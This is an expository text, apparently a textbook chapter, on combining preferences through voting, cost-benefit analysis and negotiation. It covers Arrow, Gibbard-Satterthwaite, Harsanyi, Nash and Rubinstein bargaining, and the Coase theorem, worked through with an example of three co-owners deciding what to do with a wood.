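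Another way out is to use more information. The Borda count gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, and so breaks the independence condition. *Individual and Social Welfare* (Pearce, 2021) argues that this matters little. It blames Arrow's condition on logical positivism, a philosophical movement that distrusted claims nobody could check by observation. Arrow did defend the condition on the grounds that we can't observe preferences among options that aren't available. But the political theorist Gerry Mackie replied that the condition excludes much more than that. In the American presidential election of 2000, it would have forbidden using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot.

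Voters could also grade the options. Suppose Mara rates keeping excellent, thinning good and selling poor; Petra rates thinning excellent, selling acceptable and keeping poor; and Jonas rates selling excellent, keeping acceptable and thinning poor. Thinning wins because its middle grade is "good", while the middle grade for each of the other two is "acceptable". This method satisfies versions of all five conditions, and Arrow acknowledged late in life that his framework had left it out. But it works only if "good" means roughly the same to everyone.

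Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless we can also compare one person's strength of preference with another's. With such comparisons, we can use rules that could, for example, protect the three people who would lose their jobs because of the tax.

Finally, the group could accept an incomplete ranking. It might rank one option above another only when every member does, as in Korinek and Balwit's definition of social alignment. This rule meets all of Arrow's other conditions, but it gives every member a veto. The owners in the example agree on nothing, so the rule wouldn't rank any of their options. Calling such options equally good wouldn't eliminate vetoes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that if ties needn't be transitive, any rule that satisfies Arrow's remaining conditions gives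 some set of people, possibly just one person, the power to decide when they all agree, and gives each of them a veto.

### Strategic voting

A secret ballot protects Mara from her colleagues' disapproval, but she may still have a reason to misreport her preferences. Suppose the owners first choose between keeping the wood and thinning it, and then between the winner and selling. Mara likes keeping best and selling least. If everyone votes honestly, keeping wins the first round but loses to selling. If she votes for thinning in the first round instead, thinning wins that round and then beats selling, so she gets her second choice rather than her last.

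The Borda count has the same weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. A first place earns four points and a last place earns one, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B falls to 9 points and A wins. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that he had designed his system for honest people.

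Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that the problem is general, and Mark Satterthwaite reached the same result independently. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that always picks one winner without using chance, works for any combination of rankings, and can elect any of three or more options. Under such a rule, either one voter is a dictator or some voter can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. The chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* calls this "manipulation" purely as a technical term, which doesn't imply that Mara's vote for thinning is dishonourable.

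The theorem doesn't show how often voters will be in such a situation or recognise it. Mara needs to know how her neighbours will vote, and few people know that much about an electorate of millions. The theorem also has exceptions. Drawing one ballot at random and carrying out that voter's first choice gives nobody a reason to lie, though few people would want to choose a government that way. With single-peaked preferences, choosing the middle of the voters' stated ideals also gives nobody a reason to lie. Someone who wants a €4 tax gains nothing by asking for €10, because the middle stays at €2.

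### Harsanyi's theorem

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings of certain outcomes. If people also have preferences among gambles, there is an argument for adding up their utilities, which John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three premises. Each person's preferences among gambles satisfy the rules of expected utility that applied to Jill and her ice cream. The group's preferences satisfy them too. And if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and better if it is also better for someone. From these premises, it follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

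*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive this using an example with two people and four kinds of fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana has a utility of 1 for each and a coconut 0. Suppose an apple has a utility of 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry 0.5 for Bob. On the group's scale, a banana for each person counts as 1 and a coconut for each person as 0. Suppose the group values a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob at 0.7, and the reverse at 0.3.

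When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's preferences matter, so an apple for her is worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to the group. In the same way, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann is worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. To find the value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, compare two ways of tossing a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob | Coconuts for both |
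| Separately | Apple for Ann, coconut for Bob | Coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob |

Ann has an even chance of an apple in both gambles, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Neither minds which gamble they face, so the group must be indifferent too. The separate gamble, in which only one of them gets their fruit, is worth half of 0.42 plus half of 0.15. The joint gamble, in which both or neither do, is worth half the value of both getting their fruit. That value must therefore be 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57, the weighted sum.

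Someone who values equality in itself may object that the group shouldn't be indifferent between the gambles just because Ann and Bob are. The joint gamble always leaves them with similar fortunes, while the separate one always leaves only one of them with a coconut. Others object that people may agree to a gamble only because they disagree about the odds, and that a group needn't defer to beliefs that can't all be right.

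Even if we accept the premises, they don't determine the weights. The group could have started from 0.5 and 0.5, or from 0.9 and 0.1, instead of 0.7 and 0.3. Someone has to choose Harsanyi's weights, unlike those that a market implies. Because each person's scale is arbitrary, even equal weights mean nothing until we can compare Ann's well-being with Bob's. If we can, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's principle of impartiality gives everyone the same weight on a common scale. Under this principle, the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which person has which level of well-being. Harsanyi thought that anyone who ranks policies consistently must act as if they could compare people's well-being, even if they have too little information to do it well.

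Sen and the economist John Weymark object that Harsanyi hasn't shown that he is adding up well-being. Utility in his theorem measures how people rank gambles. Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with none have a total of about 3.2. Well-being adds up to 10 in both cases, so utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should be indifferent between them, but maximizing total utility would mean choosing the equal distribution.

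In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves replies that the objection assumes a precise measure of well-being that probably didn't exist before decision theory. Calling one box "twice the size" of another could mean it has twice the height or twice the volume, and neither reading is correct until we settle which we mean. Greaves argues that early utilitarians were similarly imprecise when they spoke of amounts of happiness, so Harsanyi was entitled to define the measure using people's preferences among gambles. She thinks the rest of the dispute is about words.

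Sen and Harsanyi could accept the same ranking of policies and disagree only about whether to call it utilitarian. In the square-root example, each person would rather have 5 units of well-being for certain than toss a coin for 10 or nothing, and the group prefers equality to the same degree. On this reading, the theorem ties a society's aversion to inequality to its members' aversion to risk, which is a substantial result even if it doesn't establish utilitarianism. The missing weights are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the theorem, and Greaves accepts that criticism.

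### Parliaments, parties and agencies

Most citizens rarely vote on policies. They elect representatives, who decide which policies to vote on and how to vote. Control of the agenda matters even without a cycle. Suppose there is no tobacco tax, and the chair of a committee wants one of €5. If the committee can only accept or reject the chair's proposal, the chair can propose €3.90, and a member whose ideal is €2 will accept it because it is slightly closer to €2 than no tax is. With the five voters described earlier, the proposal passes by three votes to two, although any of them could have defeated it by proposing €2 if the rules had allowed it.

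Representatives can also trade votes, which lets them express how strong their preferences are. Suppose that a bridge would benefit the north of a country by 8 and harm the south and the east by 3 each, while a harbour would benefit the south by 8 and harm the north and the east by 3 each. Each project would lose by two votes to one, although each has a total gain of 2. If the north and the south agree to support each other's projects, both pass, and the two regions gain 5 each. But they would make the same deal if each project benefited its own region by only 5. The north and the south would then gain 2 each while the east lost 6, so the country would be worse off.

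Parties combine many issues into one choice, and this can distort the result. Suppose there are five voters and three issues. Two voters agree with the Blue party on everything. The other three each agree with the Red party on two issues and with Blue on one, and that one issue is different for each voter. Red wins by three votes to two, although on each issue three of the five voters prefer Blue's position. The judges in the discursive dilemma had the same problem.

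Government agencies make many decisions without a vote, such as how much noise to allow from a new runway. They often use cost-benefit analysis as a substitute for asking everyone. They estimate how much each person affected would pay to get or avoid a change, and recommend the change if the gains exceed the losses. The estimates come from surveys and from people's behaviour, such as how much less they pay for houses near an airport.

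Unlike a majority vote, this test takes intensity into account. If a runway is worth €10 a year to each of 80 people, and each of 20 others would pay €60 a year to avoid the noise, the runway would win a referendum but fail the test, because its benefits total €800 a year and its costs €1,200. But the test measures intensity in money. If the 20 people were poorer and could pay only €30 each to avoid the same noise, the runway would pass. It would not be a Pareto improvement, because the test doesn't require the winners to compensate the losers. The agency must also choose a discount factor, although people differ in patience, and decide whether to use the values they reveal as consumers or as citizens.

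### What one vote is worth

In a large election, one vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance of this a week before the 2008 American presidential election. They multiplied the probability that a state's electoral votes would be necessary for victory by the probability that the state's vote would be tied if they were. A voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. The national average was 1 in 60 million.

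Suppose that the better candidate's victory would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. With a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, the expected value of a vote depends almost entirely on how much the voter cares about strangers:

| Weight on each stranger, relative to self | Value of the victory to the voter | Expected value of voting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $0.00001 |
| 0.001% | About $300,000 | About $0.03 |
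| 1% | About $300 million | About $30 |

Voting isn't worth even a short walk for someone who cares only about themselves, but someone who gives each stranger 1% of the weight they give themselves could sensibly spend an hour on it.

The size of the electorate matters less than one might expect. Doubling it roughly halves the chance that a vote is decisive, but doubles the number of people who benefit. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, reports a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that puts a lower limit on this chance. Suppose that a forecast of the underdog's vote share has a single peak, somewhere below 50%. Above 50%, each result is then less likely than the one before, so a tie is at least as likely as the average winning result. There are about *n*/2 winning results in an electorate of *n* people. If the underdog wins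 with probability *p*, the chance of a tie is therefore at least about

2*p*/*n*.

With a million voters and a 10% chance for the underdog, the limit is 1 in 5 million. It doesn't apply directly to American presidential elections, which depend on separate contests in each state, and it is of little use where the underdog has almost no chance. Gelman notes that the probability of a tie in California is far lower than 1 divided by the number of people who vote there.

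The philosopher Zach Barnett uses similar reasoning in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*. He considers voting rational if the chance of deciding the election is at least one in the number of citizens, and if the better candidate would bring the average citizen a benefit at least twice the voter's cost of voting. But the voter also has to know which candidate is better. If the voter is only 60% sure, and the wrong choice would do as much harm as the right one would do good, the $30 falls to $6. People's concern for others probably doesn't add up in this way, either. A person who gave each stranger a weight of 1% would donate a dollar whenever it brought strangers more than $100 in benefits, and many regular voters wouldn't.

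Even a much weaker concern for others can determine how people vote. Ann's shopping barely affects anyone else, but an election affects her and 300 million other people. Her small chance of deciding it reduces her own expected benefit and everyone else's in the same proportion. If she gives each stranger a weight of only 0.001%, their combined gains matter 3,000 times as much to her as her own $100. She might not think voting is worth the trip, but if she goes, she should choose what she considers best for the country. She would therefore look selfish as a shopper and public-spirited as a voter, even though her preferences are the same.

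### Do people vote for their own benefit?

People do vote for their own benefit when the stakes are large and obvious. Donald Green and Ann Gerken found in 1989 that Californian smokers and non-smokers had otherwise similar politics but disagreed sharply about cigarette taxes and smoking restrictions. Mara, who smokes and supports the tax, is therefore unusual. Mikael Elinder, Henrik Jordahl and Panu Poutvaara studied two Swedish elections in the 1990s. Before the first, the Social Democrats proposed cuts affecting parents of young children, and before the second they promised such parents generous support. These parents moved away from the party in the first election and towards it in the second, compared with parents of older children, whom the policies hardly affected.

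People's own finances explain less of how they vote on broader questions. In 1981, Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet found that Americans' votes depended more on how they thought the national economy was doing than on whether their own household was better off. This fits the idea that people vote for the public good, but a selfish voter might also judge a government by the national economy, because it is a better guide than last year's pay rise to how that government will affect their income.

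James Fowler tested the link with altruism more directly in 2006 by having people divide money between themselves and a stranger, then comparing their generosity with whether they voted in real elections. Generous people who identified strongly with a party were much more likely to vote than generous people who didn't. This fits the calculation, because caring about others gives someone a reason to vote only if they think one side would do more good. The legal scholar Tun-Jen Chiang adds that voters may care about some groups more than others. If a dollar does everyone equal good, a policy that moves money from the rich to the poor without raising the total gives an impartial voter little reason to turn out, but it gives a strong reason to someone who cares especially about the poor.

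A rival explanation is that people don't vote to change the result at all. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook wrote the reward from voting in 1968 as

*R* = *PB* − *C* + *D*,

where *P* is the chance of deciding the election, *B* the benefit if one's side wins, *C* the cost of voting, and *D* the satisfaction of voting itself. If *PB* is close to zero, people vote because of *D*. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky later compared voters to fans cheering at a match, who don't expect to affect the score. On this view, a vote for the poor may show only that the voter likes to take the side of the poor, and they might choose differently if the decision were theirs alone.

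Gelman doesn't deny that people have such motives. He argues only that voting can also make sense as a way to change the result, if the voter cares about others and lives where the election is close and important. Both accounts predict that people will vote for more than their own benefit, so we can't choose between them from that finding alone.

They make different predictions about what happens when a vote is less likely to matter. If voters express principles because a single vote is unlikely to cost them anything, they should vote on principle more often as their chance of deciding the result falls. Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni found this pattern in a 2009 experiment in which some participants could vote for an option that was fairer but would cost them money. Jean-Robert Tyran had found little sign of it in 2004, when he asked people to vote on whether everyone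 in their group should give money to charity. Participants were more likely to vote for the donation if they expected others to do the same. The egg experiment also counts against the expressive account, because votes and purchases differed more in the small groups, where each vote was more likely to decide the result.

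## Combining preferences through negotiation

When Mara, Petra and Jonas vote on their wood, two of them can overrule the third. In a negotiation, nobody has to accept an agreement they like less than no agreement. Negotiators can also offer each other money, which lets them show how much they care about the outcome.

### The disagreement point

The disagreement point is what each party gets if a negotiation fails. Suppose a household would pay up to €100 for a load of firewood, and the only woodcutter in the valley would accept as little as €20. When there were five households and five woodcutters, competition kept the price between €50 and €60, but now the two sides could settle on any price between €20 and €100, because both would prefer it to no sale. The gain from agreement is €80, and if they share it equally, the price is €60.

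If the woodcutter then gets an offer of €50 from the next valley, the gain from agreement falls to €50, and splitting it equally gives a price of €75. The household pays €15 more, although it wants the wood no more than before. The results of negotiation therefore depend on people's alternatives as well as their preferences, which is why unions build up strike funds and employers stockpile goods before a strike.

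### Nash's solution

It is harder to say what an equal share is when people value money differently or are bargaining over something else. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two people who are fully rational, equally good at bargaining and familiar with each other's tastes. Nash, a mathematician, required their agreement to meet four conditions:

- no other possible agreement is better for both;
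- if their positions are exactly symmetrical, they gain equally;
- the result stays the same if we double all of one person's utility numbers, since the scale is arbitrary;
- taking away options that they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change what they choose.

Only one rule meets all four. It selects the agreement with the largest product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point,

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

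where *u* is a person's utility from the agreement and *d* their utility if there is none.

Suppose Ann and Ben can have $100 if they agree on how to divide it, and nothing otherwise. Ben's utility is the number of dollars he gets. Ann's is the square root of the number she gets, so each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before.

| Ann's share | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Product |
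|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 5 | 75 | 375 |
| $33.33 | 5.77 | 66.67 | 385 |
| $40 | 6.32 | 60 | 379 |
| $50 | 7.07 | 50 | 354 |

If Ann has *x* dollars, one more dollar raises her utility by a fraction of about 1/(2*x*) and lowers Ben's by 1/(100 − *x*). The product of their utilities is largest when these fractions are equal, which happens when Ann gets $33.33 and Ben gets $66.67.

Rescaling the utilities so that each person has 1 at this division shows why the four conditions lead to it. No agreement then gives them a total of more than 2. An even split, for example, gives Ann 1.22 and Ben 0.75. If they could choose any pair of utilities adding up to 2 or less, their positions would be symmetrical, so they would gain equally, and the best equal result is 1 each. That result was already available in the original problem, so removing the extra options shouldn't change it.

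Ann gets less than half because she is less willing to risk losing everything. Suppose they are about to split the money evenly, and Ben demands $60. For the extra $10, he would accept up to a 17% chance that the talks break down. Ann would accept at most an 11% chance of a breakdown to avoid dropping to $40, so she gives way first. Once she is down to $33.33, she would risk more than Ben to stop him taking another $10. The economist Frederik Zeuthen described bargaining this way in 1930, and Harsanyi later showed that this process leads to Nash's solution.

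Roth and Rothblum (1982) explain in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that Nash's solution makes risk aversion a disadvantage when people bargain over outcomes that involve no risk. Risk aversion can be an advantage when the agreement is a gamble that might leave someone worse off than no agreement, because a cautious person needs better terms to accept it.

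Nash's solution doesn't require us to compare Ann's utility with Ben's. Doubling all her numbers would double every product in the table, so the same one would still be the largest. We therefore don't have to find the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. But needing the money more than Ben does gives Ann no claim to a larger share, and she gets a smaller one if being poor makes her cautious.

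The outcome also depends on whether the parties can pay each other. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, because this raises the product of their gains. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 from the whole exchange and Jack would gain 4, a product of 56. When he gives it to Jack, they gain 12 and 5, a product of 60. If the values were in dollars and they had cash, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack $5, and each would gain $9.

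### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Nash's fourth condition is the most controversial. Suppose that Ann, like Ben, now values every dollar equally, so that Nash's solution gives them $50 each. Then a new rule forbids Ben to receive more than $50. Nash's solution still gives them $50 each, because they can still split the money evenly. But Ben would be getting the most he could, while Ann could still hope for the full $100.

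In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed that each person should instead get the same fraction of their largest possible gain. With the limit on Ben, Ann gets $66.67 and Ben gets $33.33, which is two-thirds of the maximum for each. In the original example, where Ann's utility is the square root of her dollars, she gets $38.20 instead of $33.33, and both get 61.8% of their highest possible utility.

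Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's fourth condition with monotonicity, which requires that Ben not end up worse off if new options let him have at least as much as before, whatever Ann gets. Nash's solution can violate this. Suppose Ann and Ben must choose a joint business plan and can't pay each other, though they may draw lots between plans. One plan pays Ann $100 and Ben nothing, another does the reverse, and a third pays each of them $75. Nash's solution selects the third. Then someone devises a plan that pays Ann $100 and Ben $70. The product of their payoffs is 7,000, compared with 5,625 for the third plan, so Nash's solution selects the new plan and Ben gets $5 less. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, they would draw lots between the new plan and Ben's favourite, and each would get about $77 on average.

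No bargaining solution satisfies everyone. According to Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, Nash's solution is the only one that meets all four of his conditions, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only one that meets three of them plus monotonicity. Under Nash's solution, a new opportunity can leave Ben with less money, which an arbitrator would struggle to justify to him. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives people a reason to propose extravagant options, since even an option that nobody would choose can raise what its beneficiary could hope for.

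### Taking turns to make offers

Both solutions describe an agreement but not how people reach it. In *Bargaining and markets*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1990) present later theories that include time explicitly. In the best known, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum. If one rejects an offer, that person can make the next one a period later. The first proposer has a discount factor of δ₁ and the responder δ₂.

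The proposer should offer just enough to make waiting pointless. Let *x* be the share that the first proposer keeps when making an offer, and *y* the share that the other person keeps when it is their turn. Then

1 − *x* = δ₂*y* and 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*,

and solving these gives

*x* = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If the proposer's discount factor is 0.9 and the responder's is 0.8, the proposer gets 71%. The responder accepts the other 29% immediately, because the 36% they could get in the next period by refusing is worth only 29% to them now. If the discount factors are swapped, the proposer gets 36%.

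Agreements therefore favour the more patient person. Making the first offer also helps, but two people who each have a discount factor of 0.9 would still split the sum almost evenly, 53% to 47%. The advantage of going first disappears as the time between offers shrinks, but the advantage of patience remains. If the two people in the example could exchange offers almost instantly, the more patient one would get about 68% regardless of who went first.

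In the loan market, Ann's patience had a large influence on the interest rate because she had most of the income. In Rubinstein's model, a bargainer gets a larger share simply by being more patient. But income can still matter, because someone who has to pay the rent on Friday can't hold out for a better offer, however patient they are by nature.

Real bargainers are less calculating than those in Rubinstein's model. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* describes an experiment with unequal discount factors, in which learning and fairness, as well as rationality, affected the results. Players started from their previous agreement and adjusted their opening offers to suit their short-term interest. They also tended to refuse offers they found unfair.

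### Voting, buying and negotiating over the wood

Suppose Mara, Petra and Jonas have ruled out thinning their wood, and a timber merchant offers €120,000 for it, or €40,000 per owner. The standing wood is worth nothing to Petra, €10,000 to Jonas, who likes to walk there, and €130,000 to Mara. Compared with selling it, keeping the wood would leave Mara €90,000 better off, Petra €40,000 worse off and Jonas €30,000 worse off, a combined gain of €20,000.

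If they vote, they sell the wood by two votes to one, because the ballots don't show that Mara cares most.

If they put the wood on the market, Mara can match the merchant's price and buy her neighbours' shares for 40 each. She pays 80 to avoid a loss of 90, so she gains 10. Jonas also gains 10 if she lets him go on walking there, since he gets the full price for his share and keeps the view of the trees.

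If they negotiate, the result depends on the default. Suppose they will sell unless all three agree to keep the wood. Mara must then pay Petra at least 40 and Jonas at least 30, which leaves a gain of 20 to share. Nash's solution, extended to three people, gives each of them 6.67 of this, so Mara pays a total of 83.33. But if she can raise only 50, she can't cover her neighbours' losses, and they sell.

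Now suppose they will keep the wood unless all three agree to sell. Petra and Jonas would pay up to 70 between them for a sale, but Mara wouldn't accept less than 90, so they keep the wood and nobody pays anything.

| Procedure | Result | Mara's gain over a sale | Petra's | Jonas's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Sell | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Purchase at the merchant's price | Keep | 10 | 0 | 10 |
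| Negotiation, selling is the default | Keep | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| The same, but Mara can raise only 50 | Sell | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiation, keeping is the default | Keep | 90 | −40 | −30 |

Each owner's feelings about the trees are the same in every row. Their collective preference, in the sense of a summary of their individual preferences, therefore depends on the procedure, the default and what each owner can afford.

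Like the costs and benefits of the runway, the total of +20 depends on wealth. If Mara were poorer and could give up only 60 to keep the wood, the total would be −10. This weakens the objection that the total shows what the group really prefers and that some procedures are simply better at finding it.

### Coase's argument

If Mara has enough money, the owners keep the wood under either default, though what she pays differs by 83.33. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase made this point about neighbours who harm each other. Many economists thought that a factory whose smoke damages nearby property should pay for the damage, through compensation or a tax. Coase replied that the harm is reciprocal, because protecting the neighbours harms the factory.

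In Coase's main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, he adds the steer only if it earns him more than $3. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 not to add it. Adding the steer means giving up that payment, so the steer costs him $3 in this case too. The herd is the same size either way, and the law determines only who pays.

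Sometimes it is cheaper for the victim to avoid the harm. Suppose a field earns the farmer $2 a year, and the rancher has to pay $3 for the crops his cattle destroy there. Both gain if the rancher pays the farmer $2.50 to leave the field unplanted. A tax on cattle alone would not lead to this solution.

Coase wrote that the exact payment would depend on how shrewdly the farmer and the rancher bargained. Nash and Rubinstein tried to work out what such a payment would be. Coase also accepted that a rancher might enlarge his herd just to get a bigger payment for reducing it. He dismissed this as a manoeuvre before the agreement that wouldn't affect the long-run result, but the extra cattle could still do damage in the meantime.

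Economists later turned the argument into the Coase theorem, which holds that if people can bargain freely over a harm, they will reach the same efficient result no matter who holds the legal right. According to Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2020), in *Applications of the Coase Theorem*, the theorem requires that bargaining have no transaction costs and that people be rational and know each other's preferences. Those preferences also must not depend on people's wealth or on who holds the right. Mara's case fails the wealth condition when she can raise only 50.

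Deryugina and colleagues also describe real bargains like the ones Coase discussed. The company that bottles Vittel mineral water pays 26 farmers near its spring to use less fertiliser, although their run-off was within the legal limit. In 2016, the owners of apartments in a New York building paid $11 million to stop a developer from blocking their view, and those on higher floors contributed more. A French potash mine was dumping salt into the Rhine, which caused damage in the Netherlands. In 1972, the Netherlands agreed to pay 34% of the cost of reducing the salt. France paid 30%, and Germany and Switzerland paid the rest. At one point in the dispute, the Dutch recalled their ambassador from France.

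### How often bargainers reach efficient deals

A bargain between two willing parties shows that both preferred it to no deal, but not that it was the best deal available. Experimenters can check whether a better one existed because they set the payoffs.

Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer ran the first explicit laboratory test of the Coase theorem in 1982. In groups of two or three, one or two people had the right to choose everyone's payoffs. The others could offer part of their earnings in exchange for a different choice, and the experimenters enforced any agreement. When everyone knew the payoffs and only one person was in control, the groups chose the payoffs with the highest total in at least 89% of decisions. They did so less often when they had limited information or when two people shared control. Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee later refined the design and found that groups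 chose the highest total in 97% of cases.

But people didn't always share the gains as Nash's solution predicts. In some of Hoffman and Spitzer's pairs, the person in control could take $12 without the other's consent, while the best agreement was worth $14 in total. Nash's solution would give that person $13 and the other $1, yet in many pairs each person took $7. Deryugina and colleagues summarise a review by Peter Bohm, which found that people tended to choose a fair division over an efficient one when little money was at stake, and moved towards efficiency as the stakes rose.

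*Evaluating coasean bargaining experiments with meta-analysis* (Prante, Berrens and Thacher, 2007) combined the results of many such experiments. Bargaining costs and time limits made efficient deals less likely, while talking face to face and having more information made them more likely. Most of these experiments gave people clear rights, known payoffs and a guarantee that others would keep their promises. The high success rates therefore show what people can do when Coase's conditions nearly hold, but not how often those conditions hold outside the laboratory.

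### What prevents a deal

Coase thought costless bargaining very unrealistic. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. If this costs the owners of the wood more than 20, they have nothing to gain from an agreement, and the default determines what happens to the trees.

The parties may also disagree about what the default is. Deryugina and colleagues found that many disputes that look easy to settle go to court because each side believes it has the legal right. If a factory owner believes they have a right to make noise and a neighbour believes they have a right to quiet, each will expect the other to pay.

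Even when the rights are clear, people can hide what they want. Suppose Mara has promised Petra 40 and could pay Jonas anything under 50 and still come out ahead. She doesn't know whether he would lose 10 or 45 if they kept the wood, and thinks each equally likely. If she offers 45, he will accept and she gains 5. If she offers 10, he accepts half the time, for an average gain of 20. So she offers 10, and if his loss is 45, they sell the wood even though keeping it would have produced a combined gain of 5. Telling her that his loss is 45 wouldn't help, because Jonas would say the same if it were 10. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller both have private valuations and it is uncertain whether trade would benefit them, no voluntary procedure can generally guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

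People's valuations may also change with the default. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to half the participants in an experiment and let them trade with the rest. Since chance had decided who got a mug, about half the mugs should have changed hands, but far fewer did. Owners typically asked about twice as much as the others would pay. *Experimenting with the Coase theorem* (2019) argues that this result has four possible explanations, that only the researchers' own explanation conflicts with the theorem, and that no single experiment could refute the theorem. The theorem can still hold if it assumes that ownership doesn't affect what people want. But if Mara would demand 90 to give up a wood she expects to keep, and would pay only 60 to save one she expects to lose, the default decides the outcome even when she has plenty of money.

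Bargaining gets harder as more people are involved. If a factory needs the consent of a thousand households to emit smoke, each household can hold out for most of the gain. If the households have to pay the factory to stop, each would rather let the others pay, as with the street lamp. Coase thought that direct regulation might then be cheaper than bargaining. Larger laboratory groups have sometimes reached efficient deals, but even these groups are much smaller than a city.

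A deal among three people can be unstable if a majority can make it. Suppose Mara pays Jonas 35 to vote for keeping the wood, which leaves Petra with a loss of 40. Petra can offer Jonas 20 to vote for selling instead, which both of them prefer. Mara can then win Petra over by offering her 30 to keep the wood. That leaves Jonas with a loss of 30, so he will accept 20 from Mara to replace Petra in the deal. Some pair can always do better by abandoning the current deal. *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem* reports that when no division was stable in this sense and rights were poorly defined, bargainers cycled through deals more often and reached more inefficient agreements.

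Negotiation also leaves out people who aren't party to it. Suppose keeping the wood were worth only 60 more to Mara than selling it. The three owners would then agree to sell, since Petra and Jonas would together lose 70 by keeping it. If fifty villagers who walk there would each lose 1 from the sale, keeping the wood would be better by 40 in total, but the owners don't have to consult them. The villagers could pool their money and pay the owners to keep the wood, if they heard about the sale in time. Children not yet born can't make an offer, just as they can't bid in a market.

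## Defining a selfish preference

In the negotiations over the wood, it made no difference why Mara wanted to keep the trees. She may want to sit under them, to please the villagers who walk there, or simply to see the wood survive. Most people would call the first wish more selfish than the other two, but it is hard to state the rule they are applying. Writers have used at least six definitions of selfishness, which give different answers in cases like these:

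- Mara wants her son to finish school.
- A donor gives €50 to a food bank for the warm glow, the pleasant feeling of having given.
- A poet wants readers to admire her after her death, and thinks of this as a good thing for her.
- A man spends his savings on ruining a business partner who cheated him, and expects no benefit from it.
- A walker wants a valley to stay unspoiled even when she is too old to visit it.
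- A woman who is about to be copied, atom for atom, wants the copy to have a good life.

### Altruism in biology, behaviour and motives

Part of the confusion comes from "altruistic", the opposite of "selfish", which means different things in different fields. In biology, an organism behaves altruistically if it lowers its own fitness and raises that of others, where fitness is roughly the number of descendants it will have. The organism needn't want anything or even have a mind. Schmid (2010), in *Philosophical Egoism*, repeats the economist Ernst Fehr's example of smoking a cigarette. The smoker wants the pleasure, so the motive is self-interested, but the act is biologically altruistic because it lowers the smoker's fitness and leaves more resources for competitors. Conversely, biologists wouldn't call Mara's care for her son altruistic, however devoted she is, because helping one's own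 child usually raises one's fitness.

Some social scientists call behaviour altruistic if it benefits others and requires the person to give something up, whatever the motive. A politician who gives a month's pay to charity to win votes is altruistic in this sense. A stricter definition also requires the person to want others to do better, for whatever reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Christine Clavien and Michel Chapuisat call this "preference altruism". The politician still qualifies if he wants the charity to succeed, even if only for the sake of the votes. Most philosophers use "altruism" to mean psychological altruism, which requires a desire for another's well-being for its own sake.

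The cause of a desire is different from its object, so it's a mistake to infer from evolution that all human motives must be selfish, as people sometimes do. A thirsty person wants water, even if that desire exists only because it helped our ancestors to reproduce. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* uses a comparison from William James, in which a steamship burns coal to cross the ocean, but burning coal isn't the purpose of the voyage.

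Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz think that origins still matter to some extent. They call a child's concern for others "non-classically" altruistic if the child learned it because adults reward kindness. The distinction helps explain where concern for others comes from, but it doesn't change what the child now wants.

### A preference of one's own

Under the broadest definition, a preference is selfish if it belongs to the person who acts on it. People act on their own preferences, so by this definition everyone is selfish all the time, including all six people in the examples.

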